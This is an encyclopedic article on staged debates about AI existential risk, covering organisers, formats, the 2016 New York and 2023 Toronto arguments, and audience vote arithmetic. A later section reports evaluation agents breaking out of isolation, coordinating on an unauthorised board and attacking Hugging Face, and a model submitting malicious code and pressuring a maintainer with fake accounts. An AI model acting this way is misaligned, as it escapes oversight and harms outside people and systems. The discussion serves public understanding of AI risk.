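# Intelligence Squared, Open to Debate, the Munk Debates and other staged debates on AI risk

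## Who stages the debates, in what format and with which speakers

In a staged debate on AI risk, experts argue before an audience about whether advanced AI endangers humanity. They usually debate existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The feared source is often superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People who take the danger seriously argue that humans could lose control of such a system, and that it might pursue goals at odds with human survival. Their opponents reply that machines are nowhere near that level, or that engineers can keep them under control, and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risks. Several of the best-known debates took place in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

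The main organisers of these debates are Intelligence Squared in London, Open to Debate in New York and the Munk Debates in Toronto. Open to Debate was called Intelligence Squared U.S. until 2023, which still causes confusion.

### The organisers and their money

Two media entrepreneurs, Jeremy O'Grady and John Gordon, founded Intelligence Squared in 2002. The company became known for formal debates in the style of the Oxford Union, the student debating society, and licensed its name to independent operators abroad. An older version of its *Careers* page lists New York, Sydney and Hong Kong as places where it operated. Intelligence Squared is a commercial business that sells tickets and offers to produce podcasts and events for brands. Its partners have included IBM and the fund manager Guinness Global Investors. It now holds formal debates only occasionally, alongside interviews, panels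 and book talks.

The New York series began in 2006. Its founder, the insurance and investment executive Robert Rosenkranz, modeled it on the London events, as Bridgespan recounts, but set it up as a non-profit. Open to Debate's *About Us* lists among its funders the Rosenkranz Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and individual donors, some of whom sit on its board. The organization is small, with revenue of $2.92 million and expenses of $3 million in 2023, according to ProPublica's *Open To Debate Foundation*. No AI developer appears among the current funders and partners, although IBM worked with the series in 2019 to stage a debate between its program Project Debater and a human champion.

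Intelligence Squared U.S. renamed itself Open to Debate in April 2023. Its press release presented the new name as part of a campaign against polarisation and echo chambers (Open to Debate, 2023), and Clea Conner, then the chief executive, gave much the same explanation in *Make Americans Debate Again*, an interview with the libertarian magazine Reason. According to the design firm that handled the renaming, in GDUSA's *A Call To Action*, the organisation had to change its name because a for-profit British company had the same one and owned the .com address. The two explanations are compatible, but the second probably explains more about why the old name had to go. Open to Debate has since put its new name on debates it held under the old one, so a listener who finds a recording from before 2023 has to check which organisation made it.

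Peter Munk, founder of the mining company Barrick Gold, started the Munk Debates in 2008 with Rudyard Griffiths, who still moderates them. The money came through the Aurea Foundation, which Munk and his wife Melanie had founded in 2006; WNED PBS's *The Munk Debates* calls the series the foundation's signature initiative. Munk Debates' *About Us* now describes it as a programme of the Centre for Civic Engagement, funded by Aurea and more than 4,700 individual donors. Aurea's statement of purpose, reproduced in DeSmog's *Aurea Foundation*, includes strengthening the free market system. Rosenkranz sits on the board of the Manhattan Institute, a think tank with similar sympathies. In the two large AI debates, each series seated two speakers on each side, and the line-ups show no sign of these sympathies, which could matter to a motion about regulating AI companies.

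### The Oxford-style format and its scoring rule

In an Oxford-style debate, the speakers argue for or against a fixed sentence called the motion, which the Munk Debates call a resolution. Meetup's *Debate*, a local club's announcement of a debate on human extinction, describes the sequence. Audience members first vote for the motion, against it or undecided. Each speaker then makes a seven-minute opening statement. The moderator takes questions from the audience while the speakers challenge one another. After closing arguments of two minutes each, the audience votes again.

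The large organisers use different timings. At the Munk Debate on AI in June 2023, each of the four speakers had six minutes to open and then a brief rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and then closing statements, according to the online essay *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Conner told Reason that the moderator's job is to put each side's arguments to the other, so that the speakers have to answer them. This is the main protection against speakers simply reciting prepared positions.

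Each side's swing is its share of the second vote minus its share of the first. The side with the larger swing wins, even if it has less support at the end. Suppose the For side goes from 60 to 64 per cent, the Against side from 20 to 32, and the undecided from 20 to 4. The Against side wins by 12 points to 4, although nearly two thirds of the audience still support the motion. If voters cannot choose "undecided", one side's gain equals the other's loss, so a single number gives the result.

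A panel discussion omits most of this. A chair puts questions to several experts, nobody has an assigned side, and there is usually no vote. Speakers can agree, qualify their views or change the subject without letting down a partner. A podcast debate keeps the motion and the two sides but has one speaker on each, often with no audience in the room. The Munk Debates produce a series of these. The format allows more time for a single exchange, but each side's case depends on one person.

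### The AI events

The New York series was the first to take up the subject, in March 2016, with the motion "Don't trust the promise of artificial intelligence". The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the internet entrepreneur Andrew Keen argued for the motion, and the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt and the bioethicist James Hughes argued against it. A later retrospective, Open to Debate's *Do The Dangers Of Artificial Intelligence Outweigh Its Blessings?*, lists the event under a different title, about risks that could outweigh rewards. It also covers a 2018 debate on whether automation would crash democracy, where Keen returned to argue that fears of economic displacement were overwrought.

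On 24 February, Open to Debate (2023) released a 50-minute programme in which Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, debated the entrepreneur Keith Teare on the question "Will ChatGPT do more harm than good?" Open to Debate's *Newsletter*, written in the voice of the chatbot, previewed Marcus's points about racist and sexist output and disinformation, and Teare's about uses in healthcare and the environment. Some public radio stations aired the programme under the organisation's old name, as Maine Public did in mid-March with *Intelligence Squared U.S.: Will ChatGPT Do More Harm Than Good?* (2023).

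A week after that broadcast, Marcus argued the same side on the Munk podcast, this time against the journalist Jeremy Kahn. In Munk Debates' *ChatGPT Debate* (2023), Kahn compared the alarm to earlier fears that the printing press and broadcasting would obliterate the truth, and said they had instead expanded people's ability to express themselves. Marcus argued that these systems could do harm in many ways, some of them serious, but neither speaker's case relied on the risk of extinction.

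An earlier episode of the Munk podcast, *The Rise of Thinking Machines Debate*, was on the resolution that the pursuit of true AI is "one of the great existential risks of our time". The introduction contrasted scientists who want control built into the algorithms now with critics who think talk of superintelligence overrates machines and underrates human thought. In June 2023 the Munk Debates held a main-stage debate on the question in Toronto. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the resolution as "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Complexity Digest's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) introduces Bengio as a professor in Montréal and Tegmark as a professor at MIT.

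London's nearest equivalent, three months later, was a panel discussion advertised as "a debate". Southbank Centre held *Is AI an Existential Threat to Humanity?* at the Queen Elizabeth Hall, with tickets from £15. The speakers were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation; Carl Miller, who studies social media at the think tank Demos; and Sougwen Chung, an artist who works with machines. Madhumita Murgia of the *Financial Times* chaired. Southbank Centre (2023) also streamed the event free on 28 September. Neither the venue nor the organiser mentions sides or a vote, and Intelligence Squared describes the recording with the words "our panel discussed".

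Since then Intelligence Squared has continued to hold events on AI but has avoided the formal debate format. *Can Britain Become an AI Superpower?* (2026) was a panel on investment, energy costs and regulation, held in partnership with Guinness Global Investors. In *Demis Hassabis and Sebastian Mallaby on The Quest for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the head of Google DeepMind appeared with Mallaby, who had written a new book about him. Fortune (2026) covered the event. The year-long series *The Age To Come* (2026) added evenings on growth and on intelligence.

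Open to Debate has continued to hold real debates, but on narrower questions. It announced one on dating a chatbot for June 2025, and its 2026 programme covered work, college learning and deepfakes. No Open to Debate event on extinction or superintelligence from 2024 to 2026 was found, nor was any formal Intelligence Squared debate on either topic.

Other hosts have taken up the larger question. On Liron Shapira's podcast Doom Debates, Tegmark argued in November 2025 for banning superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, argued against. The running order in Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025) leaves about 84 minutes for discussion between the opening and closing statements, twice as long as in Toronto, with half as many speakers. In February 2026 the Qatari series Doha Debates held a town hall,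 *Is humanity ready for the intelligence explosion?* (2026), with the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, the transhumanist Max More and Nabiha Syed of the Mozilla Foundation. The American Museum of Natural History in New York also devoted its 2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate to AI. Despite its name, the event seems to have been a panel of experts in computation, statistics, ethics and public policy, judging by the summary in Lara Translate's *The Rise and Reckoning of AI* (2026).

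| Host | Date | Motion or title | Speakers | Format | Vote on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to Debate | March 2016 | Don't trust the promise of artificial intelligence | For: Lanier, Keen. Against: Rothblatt, Hughes | Oxford-style | Yes |
| Open to Debate | Spring 2018 | Automation will crash democracy | For: Ian Bremmer, Yascha Mounk. Against: Keen, Alina Polyakova | Two against two | None found |
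| Open to Debate | 24 Feb 2023 | Will ChatGPT do more harm than good? | For: Marcus. Against: Teare | One against one | None found |
| Open to Debate | 10 June 2025 | Dating an AI chatbot | A psychology professor, an evolutionary biologist | One against one | None found |
| Open to Debate | 25 Feb 2026 | Will AI make work obsolete? | Andrew Yang, Chris Hughes | One against one | None found |
| Open to Debate | Autumn 2026 | Will generative AI enhance or stunt college learning? | Rumman Chowdhury, Ravi Pendse; Marcus, Cathy O'Neil | Two against two | None found |
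| Open to Debate | 13 Nov 2026 | Should AI deepfakes be treated as protected political speech? | Nina Jankowicz, Robert Corn-Revere; Susan Benesch, Ryan Calo | Two against two | None found |
| Munk Debates | Before 2023 | Pursuing true AI is among the great existential risks of our time | Names not found | Podcast debate | None found |
| Munk Debates | 22 March 2023 | ChatGPT will cause more harm than good | For: Marcus. Against: Kahn | Podcast debate | None found |
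| Munk Debates | 22 June 2023 | AI research and development poses an existential threat | For: Bengio, Tegmark. Against: LeCun, Mitchell | Oxford-style | Yes |
| Intelligence Squared | 28 Sept 2023 | Is AI an existential threat to humanity? | Russell, Whittaker, Miller, Chung | Panel | None found |
| Intelligence Squared | Jan 2026 | Can Britain become an AI superpower? | Greg Williams, Katie Prescott | Panel | None found |
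| Intelligence Squared | 14 April 2026 | The quest for artificial general intelligence | Hassabis, Mallaby | Conversation | None found |
| Intelligence Squared | 16 April 2026 | The Age of Growth | Laura Gilbert, Prashant Jajodia, Lee Ellis, Kamal Ahmed | Live event in a series | None found |
| Intelligence Squared | 13 May 2026 | The Age of Intelligence | Jon Sopel, Dimple Ahluwalia, Kamal Ahmed | Live event in a series | None found |
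| Doom Debates | Nov 2025 | Ban superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable? | For: Tegmark. Against: Ball | Podcast debate | None found |
| Doha Debates | Feb 2026 | Is humanity ready for the intelligence explosion? | Syed, Yampolskiy, More | Town hall | None found |
| American Museum of Natural History | 2026 | The rise and reckoning of AI | Experts from several fields | Panel | None found |

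### Who gets a seat, and what the wording lets them argue

Most of the 2016 speakers in New York wrote about technology, invested in it or worried about its ethics. All four speakers in Toronto did AI research. The choice of speakers determines which disagreements can come up. Researchers can argue about whether a more capable system would stay under control, and they can catch one another's technical errors. But when eminent researchers sit on both sides, a lay audience can't use credentials to decide whom to believe. Speakers like New York's draw the argument towards jobs, inequality and what it means to be human, where listeners can weigh their own experience against the speakers'. The London debate had a researcher, an artist and two people who study the social effects of technology. That mix widens the subject but makes a full cross-examination of any one claim unlikely.

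A formal debate also needs people willing to defend a yes or a no. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at a few per cent, and is unsure what follows, suits a panel better than either debating team. Few people seem willing to take a side, given how often Marcus, Tegmark and Keen recur. The head of a leading AI laboratory appears in the table only once, in a conversation with his biographer, where nobody was assigned to oppose him.

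Conner told Reason that four debaters and a moderator negotiate the wording of each motion, since a few words can give one side the advantage and a guest may refuse to appear on those terms. Occasionally a debater has accepted the motion but then declined to argue it on stage, leaving a partner to make the case almost alone.

The wording "poses an existential threat" specifies no probability or date. The For side can argue that a small chance of extinction is enough to count as a threat, the Against side can argue that a threat must be more than a bare possibility, and listeners decide for themselves how likely extinction has to be. The Against side can also concede disinformation, job losses and concentrated corporate power without conceding the motion. The earlier podcast wording, "one of the great existential risks of our time", is harder to defend because the For side has to show that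 AI ranks with the other great dangers.

Deciding whether something does "more harm than good" means weighing its harms against its benefits. Ordinary harms count in full, so Marcus could argue the For side without forecasting a catastrophe. The question also concerned a single product, and a verdict on ChatGPT in early 2023 has little bearing on superintelligence. "Don't trust the promise" is easier still to defend, since its supporters only have to show that the promises are unreliable.

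Debating a ban shifts the argument from prediction to policy. Someone can think superintelligence is dangerous and still oppose banning it, so Tegmark and Ball spent much of their time on safety standards, legal liability and competition with China. Shapira also had a segment on each speaker's "P(Doom)", their estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which the Toronto motion left open. The motion in Reason's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* combined prediction and policy: AI threatens human survival, and government must actively address the threat. The philosopher Susan Schneider, arguing for the motion, had to establish both claims, while her opponent, the entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe, needed to refute only one.

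Doha Debates, by contrast, assumed from the start that superintelligence is possible. This let the speakers spend the evening on whether institutions could cope if humans began to lose control. It also ruled out the sceptics' most basic objection, that no such machine is coming.

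## What was argued in New York in 2016 and Toronto in 2023

The New York debate took place on 9 March 2016, the day Google's program AlphaGo won its first game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The motion was "Don't trust the promise of artificial intelligence". The For side stressed the word "promise", and Keen told the audience that he and Lanier had nothing against the technology itself.

### New York: hype, jobs and ownership

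Lanier worked at Microsoft Research and had sold a machine-vision company to Google, so he could not easily be dismissed as afraid of computers. He objected to the stories people tell about AI. In Open to Debate's transcript, he argued that engineers cannot define "intelligent" or "conscious", so calling a system intelligent gives them nothing to measure it against. He then gave the example of translation software, which works because companies collect examples from millions of human translators, most of whom don't know their work is being used. If everyone treats the software as an independent mind, those translators look obsolete and go unpaid, even though it still needs new translations from them every day.

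Keen said the machines would be owned by Google, Facebook and Amazon, companies that he said were not wicked but cared about profit and monopoly. He thought the promise of a life without work was as unrealistic as Marx's version of it.

Rothblatt, defending the most ambitious version of AI's promise, argued that engineers could reproduce what a mind does without copying the brain, just as an aeroplane flies without copying a bird. She imagined a "mental wheelchair" for people with dementia. She expected machines to be friendly because people would reject hostile AI, as they refuse to buy cars whose brakes fail. Hughes defined AI broadly enough to include laws, universities and standard operating procedures, all of them ways of writing down human intelligence for others to use. He said that whether everyone benefited would depend on politics, since AI would not tax the rich or create a safety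 net.

The sharpest exchanges were about jobs, on which the Against side was divided. Hughes expected machines to do every job eventually and looked forward to the end of "wage slavery". Rothblatt expected new occupations to replace the old ones, as they had when most people stopped farming. Keen told them to make up their minds. Lanier objected to a basic income for people whom machines had supposedly made useless, because he thought those people were still needed.

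The debaters hardly mentioned extinction until an audience member and the moderator, John Donvan, raised it. The audience member asked how humans could stay safe once a machine was smarter than they were and could replicate itself. Rothblatt replied that a truly intelligent machine would have to be as human as we are. Later Donvan brought up Elon Musk's remark that AI researchers were "summoning the demon". Keen said a robot takeover was absurd to expect within five or ten years, though not impossible in the long run, and called the subject "an unhealthy part of the debate". Hughes agreed that the danger was remote, and suggested preparing for it as one prepares for cyberattacks, for example by being able to switch off parts of the internet. Donvan remarked that debaters who agree with each other are in trouble, and ended the round.

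Press accounts from the time fit the transcript. Scientific American's *Is Artificial Intelligence Being Oversold?* states the main issue in its title, and a column that Open to Debate republished as *Don't Trust People Who Worship Technology* praises Lanier and Keen for their case against "tech utopianism". A vote for this motion was therefore a vote against hype, and is very little evidence of whether the voter feared extinction.

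Lanier said there was no useful distinction between a smart machine that hurts people and a malfunctioning one, since both are badly engineered. That is right about a drone that shoots the wrong person, but it leaves out a machine that works against the people trying to repair it, which was the kind Bengio worried about in the later Toronto debate.

### Toronto: four researchers, three positions

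The Toronto debate sold out Roy Thomson Hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Griffiths interviewed the four speakers beforehand, and the transcripts that The Hub (2023) published are often clearer than the exchanges on stage.

Bengio had changed his mind. He told Griffiths that recent systems had improved through more computing power and data, without any scientific breakthrough. They still lacked what he called System 2, the slow reasoning people use to check their first thoughts, but many researchers were working on it and might need only a few years. He argued that the brain is a biological machine, so people can presumably build other machines as capable, and that computers can share what they learn far faster than humans can. Once such machines were widely available, he said, somebody would misuse them or give them a badly specified goal. A system pursuing almost any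 goal has reason to keep itself running and to control its surroundings, since it may otherwise fail. He did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself, but he wanted work to start now even if the danger was 20 years off, given how slowly governments had acted on climate change.

Tegmark described three routes to catastrophe. An AI could pursue a goal that conflicts with ours and destroy us as a side effect, much as people have wiped out species by clearing forests for money. A murderous person could give orders to an obedient AI. Or companies, armies and governments that let AI make their decisions could outcompete those that don't, until humans were neither in control nor economically useful. This last route doesn't require a rogue AI or a malicious person, but Tegmark didn't explain how it would lead to extinction, saying only that it "could end badly". Tim Scarfe and David Foster complain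 in MLST's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary* that he gave no credible mechanism, and on this point they are right.

LeCun thought AI safety was an engineering problem like any other. He said that asking how to make human-level AI safe in 2023 was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930, before anyone had invented them. He expected engineers to start with a system about as clever as a mouse, test it in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and make it smarter only once it behaved. He proposed "objective-driven AI", in which built-in goals and safety limits would govern the system's behaviour, though he admitted that nobody had built it or knew if it worked. He argued that if criminals had powerful AI, the far more numerous good people would have better AI. He also said that if researchers found they could not make a system safe, "we're just not going to build it".

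Mitchell doubted that such a machine would arrive in the foreseeable future. She told Griffiths that language models learn passively from text, while people learn by acting on the world from infancy, and that much of what people know is never written down. She cited a newspaper story that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. According to Mitchell, a human had suggested hiring someone and had done all the typing, and GPT-4 could not get online. Video Highlight's summary of the recording reports that she added on stage that people had made similar predictions about superintelligence in the 1950s and 1960s and had been wrong. She also said that terrorists could already find instructions for weapons, and that society had many layers of protection against them.

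On the Against side, LeCun expected human-level AI and thought people could control it, while Mitchell thought it was too remote to plan for. Either view is enough reason to oppose the motion, but a listener whom LeCun convinced that human-level AI was coming could no longer rely on Mitchell's reassurance. *Munk Debate on AI*, a short commentary on the forum LessWrong, makes a related complaint. Its author wanted a second opponent who would argue that such AI can easily be made safe.

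### Would a machine that understands our wishes act on them?

Mitchell called it a fallacy to imagine a machine that is smarter than people in every respect yet lacks common sense. If asked to fix climate change, she argued, a machine that smart would know that nobody wanted it to do so by killing everyone. She had made the same argument against Stuart Russell in the earlier Munk podcast on "true AI". According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she said a machine that couldn't grasp what we really mean by incomplete instructions would not deserve to be called truly intelligent.

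This is a good objection to stories about an AI that takes an order too literally, but an AI could know what someone wants without wanting it too. In *Munk AI debate* (2023), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who sides with Bengio and Tegmark, points out that "common sense" includes both facts, such as mice being smaller than elephants, and values, such as it being bad to murder a friend for his belongings. Some sociopaths understand these values but are not moved by them. Tegmark made the same point on stage when he said that a more intelligent Hitler would have been worse.

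The counterexample refutes the idea that understanding guarantees good behaviour, but we can't infer from it how often training would produce a machine that understands and does not care. LeCun answered that designers choose a machine's goals. He said humans and chimpanzees seek dominance because they evolved in hierarchies, while orangutans have no such desire, so intelligence alone does not create it. Bengio could accept all of that, because in his account a machine seeks control as a means to some other goal, even if it has no desire for dominance. The remaining disagreement is over whether engineers can specify the goals correctly, and Bengio cited more than a decade of research suggesting that this is very hard.

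The economist Joshua Gans attended the debate firmly opposed to the motion and left with the same view, but he found all four speakers' cases superficial. In *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, he offers an argument that he says none of them made. He argues that a machine that wanted to upgrade itself would face the problem Tegmark described, that its smarter successor might not share its goals. It might therefore stop or go slowly, which would give humans time. This is a reason to doubt a sudden explosion of intelligence, but it is a weaker one if people do the upgrading, because they are competing with one another.

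### Can engineers make AI safe as they build it?

Everyone on stage accepted that engineers learn from failure. Tegmark objected to the turbojet comparison, arguing that this works only while failures are survivable. A jet crash kills the passengers and the industry learns from it, but a superintelligence that escaped control might leave nobody to learn. LeCun replied that progress would be gradual, so the dangerous faults would show up while the systems were still weak.

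His plan fails if a fault stays hidden until a system is capable enough to exploit it, or if companies skip the tests to keep up with their rivals. LeCun said nobody would buy dangerous machines, much as Rothblatt had argued about cars with bad brakes. But a buyer can usually tell when brakes fail, while a hidden fault in an AI system may be harder to notice. Tegmark did not expect the market to catch the problem, so he wanted AI companies to have to prove their systems safe before release, as drug makers do.

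Bengio pointed out on stage that LeCun was proposing solutions, which meant "there is a problem that needs to be fixed". Byrnes explains the confusion by comparing it to fires in modern cities, which seldom spread because of fire codes and fire brigades. An outsider can fairly say they are no great threat, but the fire chief has to treat them as a very serious one. LeCun judged the risk as if the future safety work were already done, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to recognise the risk so that the work would get done.

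### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Mitchell argued that speculation about human extinction takes limited attention away from disinformation, bias and job losses. She said it could also lead governments to restrict useful AI, much as unfounded fears about vaccines could deprive people of their benefits. She added that calling a product powerful enough to destroy humanity is "great marketing".

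Byrnes replies that by this logic climate change distracts from obesity, obesity distracts from something else, and so on. He also thinks the argument assumes what it should prove. If AI has more than a one in ten chance of killing everyone within 50 years, discussing the danger is hardly a distraction, and if the chance is close to zero, there was no reason to discuss it anyway.

That answers Mitchell's argument against the motion, but not her worry about politics. A real danger can still draw attention away from other real dangers if ministers and journalists have time for only one of them. One could study whether this happens by tracking budgets, laws or news coverage, but neither side seems to have brought such evidence to Toronto. The two sets of problems also partly overlap. As Byrnes notes, it is hard to see why a large model behaves as it does, which makes it harder to fix a social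 media feed today and would make it harder to control a superintelligence later.

### How likely does a "threat" have to be?

Griffiths told Mitchell that the organisers had deliberately set a high bar with the word "existential", and on stage he read out the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk. That settled how bad the outcome had to be, but the motion left open how likely it had to be, and nobody settled that. Tegmark said, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", while LeCun called the risk "negligible", and a chance of one in a hundred million would fit both descriptions.

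The few estimates the debaters gave did not help much. LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, and Mitchell said only that it was low. Bengio gave a range of 10 to 50 per cent, which listeners could easily mistake for the probability of catastrophe. A comment under *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, evidently by Bengio, explains that the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

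Byrnes thinks the speakers also kept changing the subject, arguing about when dangerous AI would arrive and whether language models would lead to it, although the motion mentioned neither. If astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, he says, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. All four speakers also drifted into policy, as if believing in a danger meant supporting a ban. Byrnes puts the risk well above 10 per cent, yet he was mildly opposed to the proposed ban on large training runs and, like Mitchell, expected language models to hit a dead end. Finally, he complains that both sides used the mood of their arguments to win people over. This is harder to verify than his other complaints, and he admits his own bias.

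### What has happened to the forecasts

LeCun made the most precise prediction. He bet that autoregressive language models, which produce text one piece at a time by predicting what comes next, would disappear within five years in favour of systems that could reason and plan. The bet runs until June 2028, but as of December 2026 these models still dominate the field, and developers have taught them to reason and plan instead of replacing them. Their continued improvement weakens his case for safety, because he also told Griffiths that such models were "intrinsically unsafe" and that this would be a problem if enlarging them led to human-level intelligence. He thought it wouldn't, so he was not worried.

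Mitchell's doubts about machine ability have held up badly in some areas and better in others. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, The Decoder reported. That is hard to reconcile with the view that language models are passive learners with little grasp of anything, though mathematics is a subject people do write down. Her narrower claim was that AI would not soon replace every aspect of human work. The Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects, is a rough test of that claim. Mazeika and colleagues reported in October 2025 that the best agent matched a human professional on 2.5 per cent of the projects. By November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Professionals still do better on most of the projects, but a forecast that relied on slow progress now looks much less safe.

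The For side also cited a forecast that proved wrong. Tegmark told Griffiths that many people expected superhuman intelligence within two years, perhaps even by the next year, but it had not arrived by June 2025. He was reporting other people's views, though he used them to argue that the danger was "very imminent".

LeCun's assurance that people would not build unsafe systems was challenged in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. That same month, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.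 The institute had left internet access on and disabled the cyber safeguards. It says no harm resulted.

LeCun had said that immature systems would stay in a sandbox and that nobody would build dangerous ones through carelessness. The Hugging Face case counts against both statements. Unlike in the CAPTCHA story that Mitchell debunked, no human was suggesting each step. LeCun could answer that these were language models, which he had already called unsafe, and that his own design remains untried. That would defend his design, but companies still built the systems he called unsafe.

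The incidents do not settle the motion. The agents at Hugging Face seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. That fits Bengio's warning about badly specified goals, but it is very different from a drive to survive or to rule. Investigators found out what had happened and could study it, as LeCun's step-by-step method requires. A break-in at a software company cannot show whether humans could recover from the escape of a far more capable system.

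All four speakers have stayed close to the positions they took in Toronto. LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to found a company that builds AI on models of the physical world. Bengio has founded LawZero, an AI safety non-profit, and is developing what he calls "scientist AI", according to Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*. Tegmark campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and in Digital Watch's *Town Hall* he contrasts the rules for AI companies with those for other industries. Mitchell still warns against hype. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, she and Narayanan discuss her example of asking ChatGPT to draw a room without an elephant. ChatGPT drew a room with an elephant and said there wasn't one.

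## What the audience votes show

Figures survive for four audience votes on AI, though some of the figures are incomplete. Two are from the New York and Toronto debates. A third is from a private event in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, where the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence. The motion held that whoever first achieved an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry had controlled of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against.

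The fourth vote was in San Francisco, where 900 people heard a debate on whether truth will survive AI. At the start, 68 per cent thought it would, according to The Free Press' *A Free Press Debate on Artificial Intelligence in San Francisco*. Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI company Perplexity, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that it would and lost to Lanier and the author Nicholas Carr.

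Two other debates have no published vote. On 9 September 2026 in Dallas, Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, defended AI against Joe Allen, a former editor on Steve Bannon's podcast. In *AI loses a Dallas debate*, the journalist Smith (2026) judged that Allen had dominated, but he mentions no vote. Schneider and Landgrebe debated on 14 November 2023 at the Soho Forum (2023), which normally polls its audience twice. Neither the Forum's announcement nor Reason's page on the recording gives a result.

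| Debate | First vote, % | Second vote, % | Swing, For side | Swing, Against side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street, 2011 (votes or %, unclear) | For 45, Against 40 | For 32, Against 33 | −13 | −7 |
| New York, 2016, in the hall | For 30, Against 41, undecided 29 | For 59, Against 30, undecided 11 | +29 | −11 |
| New York, 2016, online poll | None found | For 40, Against 60 | Unknown | Unknown |
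| Toronto, 2023, early count | For 67, Against 33 | For 61, Against 39 | −6 | +6 |
| Toronto, 2023, final count | For 67, Against 33 | For 64, Against 36 | −3 | +3 |
| Schneider and Landgrebe, 2023 | None found | None found | Unknown | Unknown |
| San Francisco, date not given | 68 thought truth would survive | None found | Unknown | Reportedly won over 23% of the audience |
| Dallas, 2026 | None found | None found | Unknown | Unknown |

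### New York's large swing

Excluding undecided voters, support for the New York motion rose from 42 per cent before the debate to 66 per cent after it. This 24-point shift was large even for Intelligence Squared US. Drutman (2016), in *How to win at Intelligence Squared US*, applied the same measure to 119 of the series' debates and found an average shift of 10.3 points towards the winner. The median for science and technology debates was 15.3 points, twice that for politics, perhaps because audiences knew least about science and technology and had no party line to follow.

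Confusion may explain some of that. People who distrusted AI had to vote for a motion that began with "Don't", and the moderator warned them twice to be careful. An attendee who wrote about the evening for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) remembered the wording confusing people, and suggested that some had first voted against the motion because they thought they were voting against AI. The writer thought the losing side had the better arguments, and one of its debaters, Hughes, ran the institute.

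To see how much confusion it would have taken to change the result, suppose c per cent of the audience voted against the motion by mistake the first time and for it the second time. Correcting their first votes reduces the For side's gain to 29 − c and changes the Against side's swing to −11 + c. The sides tie when c is 20, or about half of the people who first voted against the motion. It is hard to believe that so many misread it after a warning from the stage, so the For side probably did win, though perhaps by less than the recorded margin.

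The online poll went the other way, with 57 votes for the motion and 87 against, according to the magazine Vice. But Vice gives no first online vote for comparison, so Lanier and Keen could have won over many online viewers even though most still voted against them. People who watch an AI debate online may also be keener on technology to begin with.

The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted by fellow economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib (2020), doubts that so many people are really undecided before debates like these. He asks whether 30 per cent of an audience could truly have no view on whether it is wrong to pay for sex. It is easier to believe that many people were undecided about AI in 2016. Vice's reporter sat next to a woman who said she hadn't decided because she didn't know much about the subject.

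### The failed vote in Toronto

Before the Toronto debate, 92 per cent of the audience said they might change their minds, which Griffiths called a possible record. The voting system broke down at the end, so the audience had to email their second votes. The number of replies is unknown. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* and the comments under it report an early count of 61 per cent for the For side and a final count of 64. Munk Debates lists a 3-point swing and a win for the Against side. Because the shares are rounded, the true swing could be anywhere from 2 to 4 points.

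The essay's author also noticed on the video that a show of hands among people sitting behind the stage looked almost like a tie, and wondered if the real shift had been larger. It may have been, but those seats are a small part of the hall, and nobody had counted their hands at the start.

Munk Debates (2023) wrote, in a notice linking to The Hub's coverage, that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. This confuses the net change with the number of people who changed. If six people in every hundred switch from For to Against and three switch the other way, the swing is 3 points but nine people have changed their minds. The Toronto totals are compatible with any figure from 3 per cent to 69 per cent. The figure would be 69 per cent if, in every hundred people, all 33 opponents of the motion switched to For and 36 of the 67 supporters switched to Against.

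A swing can also appear when both sides are equally persuasive. Let p be the For side's share of the first vote, and suppose that a share s of each side switches. The For side loses sp and gains s(1 − p), so its new share is

p − sp + s(1 − p) = p − s(2p − 1).

With p = 0.67 and s = 0.10, this gives 0.67 − 0.10 × 0.34 = 0.636, or 64 per cent after rounding. Each side has persuaded a tenth of its opponents, but the Against side wins by the official rule because it had about twice as many opponents to persuade. The formula also gives the early count of 61 per cent if s is about 0.18. Equal rates of switching can't explain New York's result, because even if everyone on both sides had switched, the For side would have risen from 42 per cent of the decided vote to only 58, but it reached 66.

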